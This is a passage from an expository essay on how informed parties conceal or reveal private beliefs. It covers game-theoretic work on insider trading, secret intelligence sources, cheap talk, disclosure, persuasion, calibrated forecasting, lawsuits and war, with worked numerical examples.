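where M is the largest payoff, ignoring its sign, and pₖ is the prior of state k. For the burglar this equals 1/√T, so he can't average more than about 0.30 a night over a year. An agent that cares much more about this month than next year is in much the same position as one with only a few rounds left.

The theorem also assumes that the opponent sees what the informed player does. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, Waizmann (2022) replaces the opponent with a series of people who each play one round and care only about that round, as if the firm hired a different guard every night. As long as each guard can see all the earlier footprints, the burglar's long-run payoff is still cav u, because the footprints are there whatever the guards do.

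Now suppose the ground is dry, and a guard can find out where the burglar went only by hiring a tracker, who charges two loads of copper. No temporary guard would pay this, since a burglary costs only one load and the benefit would go to later guards. The burglar can go to the copper every night and take an average of 1/2. A permanent guard could hire the tracker on a few random nights, at little cost per night over a long game, and bring the burglar back down to 1/4. Waizmann credits this line of work to a 2000 paper by Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin.

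If both players have secrets, an endlessly repeated game may have no value. Renault gives an example from Mertens and Zamir in which one player can guarantee itself a payoff of only −1/4, while the other can't guarantee keeping that payoff below 0. Castellon Koltun and colleagues find a similar gap for some long-run objectives even when only one side has a secret. The informed player can still guarantee cav u, but the opponent may have no single strategy that holds it to that amount.

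### Trading in a crowd

The oil company had to add its own randomness, but a trader in a busy market can hide behind other people's random trades. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models one insider who knows what a share will be worth, noise traders who buy or sell at random, and market makers who compete to set the price. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer meets customers one at a time, but Kyle's market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the share's expected value given that total.

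Suppose everyone else expects the share to be worth p₀, with a standard deviation of σᵥ, and the noise traders' total order has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. With bell-shaped distributions for both, each share bought raises the price by some amount λ. An insider who knows the true value v and buys x shares expects to make x(v − p₀ − λx), which is highest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers, who know that the insider will reason this way, break even if λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ). The insider therefore buys

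x = (v − p₀)·σᵤ/σᵥ.

For example, let p₀ be $100, σᵥ be $10 and σᵤ be 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares. This raises the price to $105 on average, and the insider makes about $5,000.

The trade reveals half of what the insider knows, as measured by the variance market makers assign to the share's value, which falls from 100 to 50. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this result and describes the noise trading as camouflage. If the noise doubled, the insider would trade twice as many shares and make twice as much money, but the price would still reveal half of what the insider knows.

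### When insiders must report their trades

Noise traders no longer hide the insider's trades if the insider has to report them afterwards, as regulations often require of company insiders. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to a version of Kyle's model with several rounds of trading. Suppose the insider trades twice, with new noise traders each time, and must report its first order before the second round. If it bought exactly 100 shares for every dollar the share was underpriced, its report would reveal the share's value, so it would make no profit in the second round.

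So the insider adds random noise to its own trades. With the same numbers as before, it buys about 71 shares for every dollar of underpricing, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 707 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys about 707 shares on average, but roughly one time in six the random part outweighs the rest and the insider sells. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and offer it as an explanation for why insiders sometimes trade against their own information.

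The insider is willing to add random noise to its trades because a larger purchase earns more now but reveals more information before the next round, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel exactly. In the last round, the insider has no future profit to protect, so it adds no noise.

| | No reports | Reports after each trade |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's expected profit over two rounds | about $8,800 | about $7,100 |
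| Variance left after the first round | 69 | 50 |
| Variance left after the second round | 35 | 0 |

The requirement cuts the insider's profit by about a fifth in this example, and everyone else learns the share's value sooner. Huddart and colleagues find that both effects hold in general. The noise traders lose less, since the insider's profit comes out of their losses. But the insider still makes more than the $5,000 it would get by using all its information in the first round.

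Insiders often learn things a little at a time, whereas Kyle's insider learns everything at the start. *Kyle Meets Friedman* models an investor who keeps receiving private information and must report its trades, so it must also plan today's trade around what it expects to learn later. Hiding information is harder when several insiders know the same thing, because each has a reason to trade before the others, and the price then reflects the information sooner.

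### Protecting a secret source

British codebreakers who could read Germany's Enigma messages in the Second World War had to decide which attacks to prevent, since the Germans would change their codes if too many attacks failed. In *Strategically Acting on Information*, Wang (2024) models this problem with an agent that always knows its opponent's next move. In each period, the agent can act on this knowledge and gain 1, or deliberately miss. The opponent thinks the agent is guessing, keeps a running estimate of how often the guesses succeed, and permanently breaks off contact once the estimate exceeds a threshold.

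Suppose the opponent starts as if it had seen one success in six tries, and its threshold is 25%. If the agent acts at once and succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/7, or 29%, and the source is lost. If the agent misses once and then succeeds, the estimate is 2/8, or 25%, which is just low enough. After that, the agent has to miss three times for every further success.

Wang proves that the agent should act whenever it can do so without crossing the threshold. When acting would cross the threshold, the best choice depends on how patient the agent is. Patience is measured by the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. In this example, if δ is below about 0.62, the agent should strike immediately and lose the source. If δ is between 0.62 and 0.82, it should miss once and then strike twice, losing the source with the second strike. If δ is above 0.82, it should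 never lose the source, and in the long run it acts on one opportunity in four.

With a threshold of 1/(m + 1), the agent should protect the source forever if

δᵐ + δᵐ⁺¹ > 1,

because it can either take one last success now or wait m periods and then take two in a row. For a threshold of 10%, δ has to be above about 0.93. A more suspicious opponent therefore makes a source less worth protecting, since the agent has to wait longer between successes.

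Wang admits that this opponent is mechanical. A real one would probably notice a pattern of three misses and a success, repeated for months. All gains in the model are also the same size, but an agent that could choose would save its source for the attacks that matter most. In a two-stage game from a 2023 paper by Lee, which Wang summarises, the informed player strikes in the first stage if the prize there is large and feigns ignorance if it is small.

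In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study an opponent that thinks ahead. In each period, a target learns which of two situations it is in and makes one of two moves. A move that doesn't fit the situation lowers the target's payoff by c but may mislead a spy. A spy who can see the moves may act boldly on them or hedge, while a spy who can't see them always hedges, so any bold action proves that the spy can see the moves.

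Let c be 0.2. If the target's credence that the spy is listening is 0.2 or less, the target always makes the fitting move, and a listening spy always strikes. If the credence is higher, the target sometimes makes the wrong move on purpose, and when the credence is well above 0.2, a listening spy strikes only some of the time. Each period without a strike lowers the credence, so the target makes the fitting move more often and the spy has more reason to strike. If the credence starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.38 after one such period, below 0.22 after two and below 0.03 after three, so a listening spy strikes by the fourth period.

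The spy gains 0.25 by striking at a completely honest target instead of hedging. Once exposed, it gains only 0.01 per period from listening, because the target makes the wrong move 40% of the time. Even a very patient spy in this model eventually reveals itself, whereas Wang's patient agent never does. The difference comes mainly from whether a success can be mistaken for luck. Bils and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption doesn't fit cases like Enigma, where a bold action could have had another explanation.

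This suggests that a commander with a secret source should arrange other explanations for an action before taking it. If patrol aircraft fly over the area anyway, an attack on a submarine there is weaker evidence of a broken code, and the commander can use the source more often before losing it.

### A portfolio chosen to mislead

An agent can also hide its credence by choosing an option slightly worse than its best one. Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020), in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, simulated an investor who divides money among three stocks and has private credences about which of three market conditions holds. A rival who sees the portfolio and knows how the investor weighs risk against return can infer which credences would make that portfolio the best choice.

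The simulated investor would accept an expected cost, defined as a penalty for risk minus the expected return, up to 10% above the lowest possible. Within that limit, it picked the portfolio that would push the rival's reconstruction of its credences as far as possible from the true ones, and the reconstruction then no longer included them. In another version, the investor chose its portfolio by lottery and had to stay within the limit only on average, which hid its credences better but raised the cost. Raising the limit increased privacy only until the investor was choosing the portfolio furthest from its best one.

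An investor can often disguise its forecast slightly without losing much, because losses tend to rise slowly near the best option. Suppose the best percentage of its portfolio to hold in shares equals its credence in a boom, and its loss in dollars is the square of the number of percentage points it is off. It loses $25 if it is 5 points off and $100 if it is 10 points off, so the first 5 points of disguise cost a third as much as the next 5.

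The rival in the simulation assumes that the portfolio reflects the investor's true credence. A rival who suspected a disguise could do better, and Lourenço and colleagues warn that some portfolios would reveal the disguise because they aren't the best choice for any credence. A fixed disguise is also easy to undo, since a rival who learns that the investor always holds 10 percentage points too much in shares can subtract 10. If the investor instead tosses a coin each time to decide whether to hold 10 points too much or too little, a rival who sees 70% in shares can tell only that the credence is 60% or 80%. Randomizing still costs the investor $100 each time, and it also confuses anyone else who reads the portfolio, including a client with a right to know what the investor thinks.

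## What silence and unverifiable claims tell an opponent

An opponent who cannot read an agent's credence from its actions may ask for it. The agent can state a forecast, true or false, or refuse, and a sensible opponent will learn what it can from either response. If the opponent cannot check the forecast, it is cheap talk, meaning that the agent can state anything without direct penalty. If the opponent can check it, the forecast is a verifiable disclosure, which the agent can withhold but not falsify. Most theoretical work on direct communication assumes one of these two cases, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The paper credits the study of verifiable disclosure to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

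### Talk between opponents

Two poker players have $100 in the pot. One bets another $100 and announces that she has an 80% chance of winning the hand. Her opponent must pay $100 to call and would win the $200 already in the pot, so he should call if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in three. If he believed her, he would fold, but then she would say 80% with terrible cards too, and he would learn nothing from the announcement. If he took it as a sign of weakness and always called, she would make it only with strong cards. Because she could exploit either response, he does best to ignore the announcement.

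The same is true of any zero-sum game in which one player talks and the other then acts. The listener can ignore the talk, so he does no worse than he would without it. The speaker can keep him from doing better by choosing her words at random, whatever she knows, because his response then has no connection to the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, uses the term "babbling" for sending messages unrelated to what one knows. He states that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives both players exactly what they would get from babbling. This need not hold, he adds, when the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders but their gains and losses do not cancel out.

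Talk can also be worthless between people who are not strictly opponents. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid post whether or not she has the ability for it. The employer therefore learns nothing from her claim that she has the ability. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, the employer could ask whether she has the ability and believe her answer.

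Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than this theory predicts. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers with private information. A false forecast may therefore fool a trusting opponent, though not one who has thought about why the speaker would say it.

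### Partly shared interests

Suppose a city asks a flood forecaster for the probability of a flood and protects that share of its streets, so that a 30% forecast protects 30% of them. The forecaster gets blamed for floods that catch the city unprepared, so it would like the city to prepare as if the probability were 5 percentage points higher. The city can't trust any exact number the forecaster gives, because the forecaster would add 5 points if the city took its numbers at face value and 10 if the city subtracted 5 to correct for this.

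It can trust vaguer messages, as Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed. Let θ be the forecaster's credence, which the city initially thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let a be the city's level of preparation and b the forecaster's bias. The city's loss is (θ − a)² and the forecaster's is (θ + b − a)². In equilibrium the forecaster reveals only which of N intervals contains θ, and the city prepares for the middle of that interval. A forecaster whose credence falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths add up to 1, the lowest interval has length

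(1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

This must be positive, so 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the forecaster can send at most three distinguishable messages.

| Message | Forecaster's credence | City prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | below 13.3% | 6.7% |
| "Moderate" | 13.3% to 46.7% | 30% |
| "High" | above 46.7% | 73.3% |

A forecaster with a credence of 10% would like the city to prepare for 15%. If it says "low", the city prepares for 6.7%, which is about 8 points too little, and if it says "moderate", the city prepares for 30%, which is 15 points too much. The forecaster has no reason to exaggerate, because "moderate" is the only exaggeration available and it misses the target by more than "low" does.

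With a bias of 1 point, the forecaster could send at most seven distinct messages, and with a bias of 25 points or more it could convey no information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which proposes an honesty benchmark for language models, uses this maximum number of messages to detect advisers that reveal more than their interests would explain.

The three messages reduce the city's average squared error from 0.083 to about 0.016. The forecaster's own average loss is 0.018, but it would fall to 0.0025 if the city could rely on its exact numbers, so the forecaster is worse off because the city can't fully trust it. Promising to be honest wouldn't fix this, because the forecaster would start adding 5 points as soon as the city believed the promise.

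Babbling, or sending messages that carry no information, is also always an equilibrium, because a listener who expects it ignores the messages and a speaker who is ignored gains nothing by being informative. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and have good reason to use it. In the flood example, both sides also prefer the equilibrium with three messages to those with two or one.

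The limit on the number of messages depends partly on whether the private information has a highest and lowest value. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the information follows a bell curve, which has neither, there are equilibria with any number of intervals, however strong the bias. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a biased forecaster can send only a limited number of messages about it.

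A seller can sometimes credibly say which of two goods is better even when the buyer wouldn't believe claims about how good each one is. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller would gain nothing by praising both goods, but saying which is better raises both that good's expected value and the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer can believe the seller because the seller profits equally from selling either good. If one good had a higher profit margin, the seller would be tempted to recommend it every time.

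### How silence unravels

A landowner is selling drilling rights that are worth $10 million if there is oil under her field and nothing if there isn't. She has a signed report from an independent geologist that gives the probability of oil. Buyers initially think every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and they compete until the price equals what they expect the rights to be worth. She can show them the report or withhold it, but she can't alter it.

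If buyers treated silence as neutral, they would pay a silent owner $5 million, so every owner whose report gave a probability above 50% would show it. Buyers would then realise that silent owners had reports between 0 and 50%, with an average of 25%, and would pay them only $2.5 million. Owners with reports above 25% would then show theirs, which would lower the payment to $1.25 million, and so on. In the end, only an owner whose report gives a probability of zero has nothing to gain by showing it, so buyers treat silence as the worst case and owners gain nothing by withholding their reports.

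This is the unravelling argument of Grossman and Milgrom. It works only if buyers know that she has a report and wants the number to look high, showing the report costs her nothing, and buyers draw the right conclusion when she withholds it.

Suppose showing the report costs her $1 million, perhaps because it contains survey data that her neighbours could use. Owners with reports below 20% now stay silent. Their reports average 10%, so buyers pay them $1 million. An owner with a report of exactly 20% could get $2 million by showing it, but the cost would leave her with $1 million, the same as if she stayed silent. In general, the threshold is twice the cost as a share of the $10 million. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, credit the study of such costs to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

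Naive buyers have a similar effect. Suppose showing the report is free again, but the owner deals with one randomly chosen buyer, who pays what he thinks the rights are worth. With probability n, the buyer is naive and pays $5 million to any silent owner. Owners then withhold any report below n/(1 + n). If one buyer in four is naive, the threshold is again 20%, since a silent owner gets $5 million a quarter of the time and $1 million otherwise, an average of $2 million. If every buyer is naive, half of all owners stay silent.

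Unravelling can also fail if buyers don't know what the owner wants. Suppose the report would also go to a tax assessor who taxes land according to its prospects. Some owners would care more about the tax than the sale and would hide high numbers. Buyers would then have no obvious worst case to assume.

### Doubt about whether there is a forecast

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent person may have nothing to disclose. Suppose only half of landowners have commissioned a report, and the others can't prove they haven't. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent owner is hiding a bad report or has no report.

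Let t be the probability below which owners with reports stay silent. Half of all owners have no report, and their fields have an average probability of 1/2. A further share of t/2 have reports below t, with an average of t/2. The average over all silent owners is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

An owner with a reported probability of exactly t must do equally well by showing the report or hiding it, so the average probability among silent owners must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Owners disclose only reports above 41%, and buyers pay silent owners $4.1 million.

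About 29% of the silent owners are hiding a report. They profit because buyers can't tell them apart from the others, who would get $5 million if they could prove they had no report. Buyers reason correctly and pay the right price on average.

A little doubt goes a long way. If q is the probability that an owner has a report, the threshold becomes

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

When 90% of owners have reports, those with reports below 24% stay silent. Even when 99% have reports, an owner whose report is below 9% can stay silent and be mistaken for one of the few without one. A listener can reduce this doubt about why an owner is silent by finding out whether a forecast exists, even without learning what it is. For example, an auditor can ask whether a silent lawyer has formed a view.

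A penalty for hiding a report also lowers the threshold. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If half of the landowners have reports, and those who hide them face an average penalty of $1 million, the threshold falls from 41% to about 32%. The penalty would have to be $5 million to make every owner with a report disclose it, because if all the others did so, an owner with a report of 0% could still get $5 million by staying silent.

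Buyers may also hear from a second source, such as another geologist. Kartik and colleagues find that this doesn't change the owner's threshold if showing and hiding her report are both free. If showing it is costly, she discloses less. At her threshold, silence makes buyers too pessimistic about her field, and she expects the second source to move their beliefs closer to the truth without her having to pay. Buyers can therefore be worse off with a second source. If hiding the report is costly, she discloses more, because silence at the threshold makes buyers too optimistic and she expects the second source to reduce that optimism.

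### Committing to a rule

The flood forecaster would have gained if it could have committed to honesty. A forecaster that can commit to any rule may do better with one that is only partly honest. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow named in a 2011 paper, the forecaster chooses a rule for how its messages will depend on the truth, the listener learns the rule, and the forecaster then has to follow it.

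An example from Lipnowski and Ravid, which Wolitzky discusses, can be applied to a financial adviser. Each month she knows which of two funds, Steady or Rocket, will do better, while her client thinks each equally likely. The client gains $1,000 if he buys the better fund and loses $3,000 if he buys the worse one, so he buys a fund only if he is at least 75% sure it is the better one. The adviser earns a commission of $1,000 when he buys Steady, $2,000 when he buys Rocket and nothing when he buys neither.

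If the client believed everything she said, she would recommend Rocket every month. So with cheap talk she can average at most $1,000 a month. In the equilibrium where she averages that much, he buys Rocket only half the time when she recommends it, so she does no better by recommending Rocket than Steady.

Now suppose she commits to recommending Rocket whenever it is the better fund, and also in a third of the months when it isn't. She then recommends Rocket in two months out of three, and is right in three out of four of those. When she recommends Rocket, the client is exactly 75% sure that it is better, which is just enough for him to buy it, so he always does. When she recommends Steady, he knows she is telling the truth and buys that.

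| | Adviser's average per month | Client's average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Complete honesty, if she could commit to it | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Best rule for the adviser | $1,667 | $333 |
| Best cheap talk for the adviser | $1,000 | $333 |

The stretched-string construction used to find how much the oil company should reveal also gives the adviser's best rule. The client knows the rule and still follows the advice, because doing so leaves him better off than buying nothing. But the adviser has to be able to commit to the rule. In any month when Steady is better, she would rather recommend Rocket, and the client can't tell from one bad recommendation whether she broke the rule.

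### A forecaster with a record to protect

The client could keep a record of her forecasts and compare them with what happened. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a listener who does this and knows nothing else about the forecaster or the events. As long as the forecasts pass a calibration test, he believes each one and acts on it. If they fail, he stops, which costs the forecaster money.

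Many dishonest records pass this test. In one of their examples, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, whether rainy or dry. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster knows just as much but says only 60% or 40%. When the true chance is 80%, it says 60% two times out of three and 40% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 20%. Rain then follows 60% of its 60% forecasts, since 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. A forecaster that says 100% and 0% fails, because some days with a 100% forecast stay dry. A forecaster can therefore pass by blending its true credences into vaguer numbers, but not by exaggerating them.

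Jain and Perchet's main result is that a forecaster can pass the test and still earn as much as it would by committing to the best persuasion rule, but no more. They assume that the penalty for failing is high and that events follow a stable random pattern whose long-run frequencies settle down. For example, over 300 months, the financial adviser could tell her client that Rocket had a 75% chance of doing better in 200 of them and a 0% chance in the other 100. If Rocket did better in 150 of those 200 months and in none of the other 100, her record would be perfect. She would earn $500,000, against $450,000 for complete honesty, without having to announce a rule or ask anyone to enforce it.

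They also consider a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. It gains from a reputation for precise forecasts, but vague ones keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. For some values of these two benefits, it does best to announce only 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it says 15% on eight days out of nine and 85% on the ninth. The 85% forecast is a lie, and a user who acts on it will probably lose money. The platform's record is still perfectly calibrated, because the market does well on exactly 85% of the days when it forecasts 85%.

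A good record therefore doesn't show that the forecaster held nothing back. The manufacturer that said 40% before every lawsuit was an extreme case, and these forecasters withhold less and are harder to catch. A good record also doesn't prove that the forecaster knew anything. Foster and Vohra's randomising method passes the test without any knowledge of the weather, and Jain and Perchet find that a real expert's advantage is a wider choice of ways to pass.

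A listener with other information can test forecasts more strictly than by checking calibration alone. In the platform's market, a good day follows a good day 95% of the time. A user who looked only at days after a good one would find the platform's forecasts averaging about 77%, far below that 95%. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honesty the forecaster's best policy.

Some alternatives to the calibration test are easier for a forecaster to exploit. One common kind of learning algorithm ignores the stated meaning of a forecast and picks whichever action has worked best after that forecast in the past. Jain and Perchet construct a game in which a forecaster can get an average payoff of 2 against the calibration test but about 2.5 against this kind of learner. For the first half of the game, the forecaster says "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. Then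 it swaps the two words. The learner still relies on the honest record from the first half and adjusts slowly, so for most of the second half it takes actions that suit the forecaster.

### Never commenting

If a manufacturer calls nine lawsuits baseless and declines to comment on a tenth, the tenth plaintiff can infer that the manufacturer may consider that suit stronger. Its silence reveals nothing about any particular suit if it declines to comment on all ten. Many organisations adopt a rule such as "we never comment on estimates" for this reason.

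Silence can be uninformative even without any rule. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the employer, it will hire her only to do that task, which is worth 2 to her. If she doesn't, it will hire her as a well-paid manager, which is worth 3. She prefers silence in either case, so she can point out that her refusal to answer gives no clue to which task it is. There is also an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but only because the employer interprets anything she says, even a refusal, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is implausible.

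The landowner is in a different position, because she would like to show a good report. If her report gives a 90% probability, silence costs her $4 million compared with showing it. A rule of silence protects owners with bad reports only if owners with good ones follow it too, so she has to commit to silence before she knows the probability in her report. If buyers are sure she has done so, they will pay $5 million whatever that probability is. On average, she gets the same as she would if silence unravelled and she received $10 million times the probability.

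Buyers may doubt that she is bound. Suppose they think she is equally likely to follow the rule or to be someone who would have shown them a good report. An owner who never comments then looks the same to them as an owner without a report, so Dye's equation applies again and her silence is worth $4.1 million. She loses $0.9 million because other people say "no comment" only when it suits them. If buyers are 90% sure of her, she gets about $4.9 million. A long history of staying silent about good news would help convince them.

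The rule also has a cost when the listener could have used the forecast to make a better decision. Suppose the buyer has to spend $4 million on drilling to find out whether there is oil. Without the report, the expected revenue from drilling is $5 million, so the rights are worth $1 million. With the report, the buyer would drill only if the probability of oil was above 40%, and the rights would be worth $1.8 million on average. Uniform silence therefore loses $0.8 million on average, and the owner bears that loss because buyers compete.

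She also can't correct false rumours. If a rumour puts the chance of oil at 10% and her report says 60%, she will want to deny it. But once she has denied one false rumour, buyers will take her silence about the next as a sign that it is true.

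## Disclosing odds in bargaining, litigation and war

Unlike the poker players, the two sides in a lawsuit may gain by comparing odds, because a settlement saves them both the cost of a trial. If they are heading for trial only because they disagree about who would win, sharing what they know can leave both better off.

### The settlement range

Suppose a hotel sues a builder for $100,000 over a leaking roof, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The hotel thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects to net $60,000 from a trial ($70,000 − $10,000) and won't settle for less. The builder thinks the hotel has a 40% chance, so he expects a trial to cost him $50,000 ($40,000 + $10,000) and won't pay more than that to settle. No payment suits both, so they go to trial.

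Now suppose they exchange evidence first. The hotel shows photographs of badly laid tiles, the builder shows an email in which the hotel turned down a better roof, and both revise their estimates to 55%. The hotel will now accept $45,000 or more and the builder will pay up to $65,000, so any payment between those figures settles the case.

In general, let J be the size of the claim, p and q the chances that the plaintiff and the defendant each give the plaintiff, and c and d their trial costs. They can settle if

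(p − q)·J ≤ c + d.

Here the combined costs are a fifth of the claim, so the two sides can settle as long as the hotel's estimate is no more than 20 percentage points above the builder's. If the evidence had moved the hotel only to 65% and the builder only to 50%, they could still have settled for anything from $55,000 to $60,000. If each side is pessimistic about its own chances, they can settle without exchanging any information.

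The builder may still have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose he puts the hotel's chance of winning at 80%, while the hotel puts it at 50% and assumes that he agrees. The hotel will demand at most $60,000, which he will gladly pay. If he discloses his estimate, the hotel will know that he would pay up to $90,000 and can demand all of it. A builder who puts the chance at 20% would like the hotel to know, but the hotel has no reason to believe him, because a builder would claim 20% whatever he believed.

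### Why some cases still go to trial

In *Litigation and Settlement Under Imperfect Information* (1984), Lucian Bebchuk showed how this can lead to a trial even if both sides reason perfectly. In a simplified version, the builder knows whether he used defective tiles. The hotel has an 80% chance of winning if he did and a 20% chance if he didn't. The hotel thinks both cases are equally likely and can make one final demand.

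A demand of $30,000 would settle every case, since even a careful builder expects a trial to cost him that much. A demand of $90,000 settles only the cases with defective tiles. In the others, the hotel goes to trial and nets $10,000 on average. The high demand is worth $50,000 on average, so the hotel makes it, and half of all cases go to trial. Economists call this screening, because the demand separates careless builders from careful ones. The hotel would demand $30,000 only if it thought the chance of defective tiles was below 25%. If trials cost each side $20,000, that threshold would rise to 40%, so more expensive trials make settlement more likely.

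In 1986 Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied the reverse case, called signalling, in which the party with the private information makes the demand. Suppose the hotel knows whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20%, and the builder doesn't. Hotels with a strong case demand $90,000 and those with a weak one demand $30,000. If the builder paid both demands, weak hotels would ask for $90,000 too, so he pays every low demand but refuses three out of four high ones. A weak hotel that demanded $90,000 would then average 1/4 × $90,000 + 3/4 × $10,000, or $30,000, the same as it gets by demanding $30,000. The builder learns the hotel's chance from its demand, but most strong cases still go to trial because weak hotels would start bluffing if he stopped refusing high demands.

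Steven Shavell asked in 1989 why the parties don't show each other their evidence before trial. If everyone can prove what they know, the other side treats silence as a sign of weak evidence, as happened to the landowner with the geologist's report, and every case settles. Trials still happen when some people can't prove what they know. In the earlier example of the builder who knows about his tiles, suppose that half of the careful builders have kept their receipts. They show the receipts, and the hotel lowers its demand. A silent builder is now twice as likely to be careless as careful, so the hotel demands $90,000 from him, and the careful builders without receipts go to trial. Trials fall from half of all cases to a quarter.

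The builder with receipts may gain nothing by showing them. A trial would cost him $30,000 on average, and once the hotel has seen the receipts, it can demand the same $30,000 to settle, keeping the whole $20,000 saved by avoiding trial. He should find out how the hotel will share that saving before he shows the receipts, especially if they would do more damage as a surprise in court.

### War as a failed settlement

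In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon applied the same reasoning to states and noted the parallel with bargaining before a trial. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Each can expect $30 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

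Two rational states with the same information should agree on each side's probability of winning a war. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and by sharing it they could find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states, and that an explanation must also include what stops them from sharing what they know.

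One of his cases is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff told an imperial council on 4 February that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan's government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its army was good. To convince them, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

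On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight, since Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Days earlier, the German state secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how far Germany was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that this may have kept the British foreign secretary from seeing, until 29 July, that he needed to give a stronger warning.

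A state can make its claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. These signals are often convincing because they raise the risk of war, which a state that is ready to fight fears less than one that isn't.

### Can two rational states both expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and they dispute whether it can cause a war between rational states.

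Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational states will not go to war merely because both are optimistic about winning, provided that both know war is wasteful, war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and both can see that it is about to start. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Each could get $50 by settling, and war would cost each $20, so each fights only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 70%. Each state knows when both are choosing war. If they began with the same prior and reason correctly, each state's estimates across all such wars must on average match how often it wins them. Each would then have to win more than 70% of the same wars, which is impossible. A rational state that sees its rival ready to fight should therefore treat that as evidence that its own chances are worse than it thought.

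Critics reply that the second condition is unrealistic. A state cannot impose peace on a neighbour that wants war, and in the usual bargaining models either side can attack. War can then start because one side makes a demand that it knows a strong opponent would reject, as the hotel did. In a later draft, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue that when either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war in the models they consider.

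Judging by the lawsuits, part of this dispute is about when to measure optimism. Before the hotel makes its demand, it puts its chance of winning at 50% and the careful builder puts it at 20%, a gap too wide for settlement. Once he refuses to pay $90,000, the hotel knows that he was careful and agrees on 20%. They go to trial anyway, because the demand was final. Their beliefs therefore count as mutual optimism before the demand but not on the day of the trial. Either way, the trial happens because the builder could not or would not prove that he had been careful.

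### Feigning weakness

In the cases discussed so far, strong parties wanted to prove their strength, and weak ones wanted to imitate them. Branislav Slantchev points out in *Feigning Weakness* (2010) that a strong state that expects to fight may instead prefer to look weak, because an enemy that underestimates it will prepare badly.

Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning the $100 if it attacks by surprise, but only a 70% chance if the enemy has prepared. War again costs $20, so a surprise attack is worth $70 and an attack on a prepared enemy is worth $50. If the state reveals its strength, the enemy can prepare and then offer slightly more than $50. The state does better to say nothing, reject the low offer the enemy makes because it thinks the state is weak, and attack.

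Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China secretly moved large forces across the border after the United States dismissed its warnings. Displaying those forces might have persuaded the American command to halt its advance, but it would also have given up the advantage of surprise. So rivals can't conclude that a state is weak just because it doesn't display its forces.

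### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

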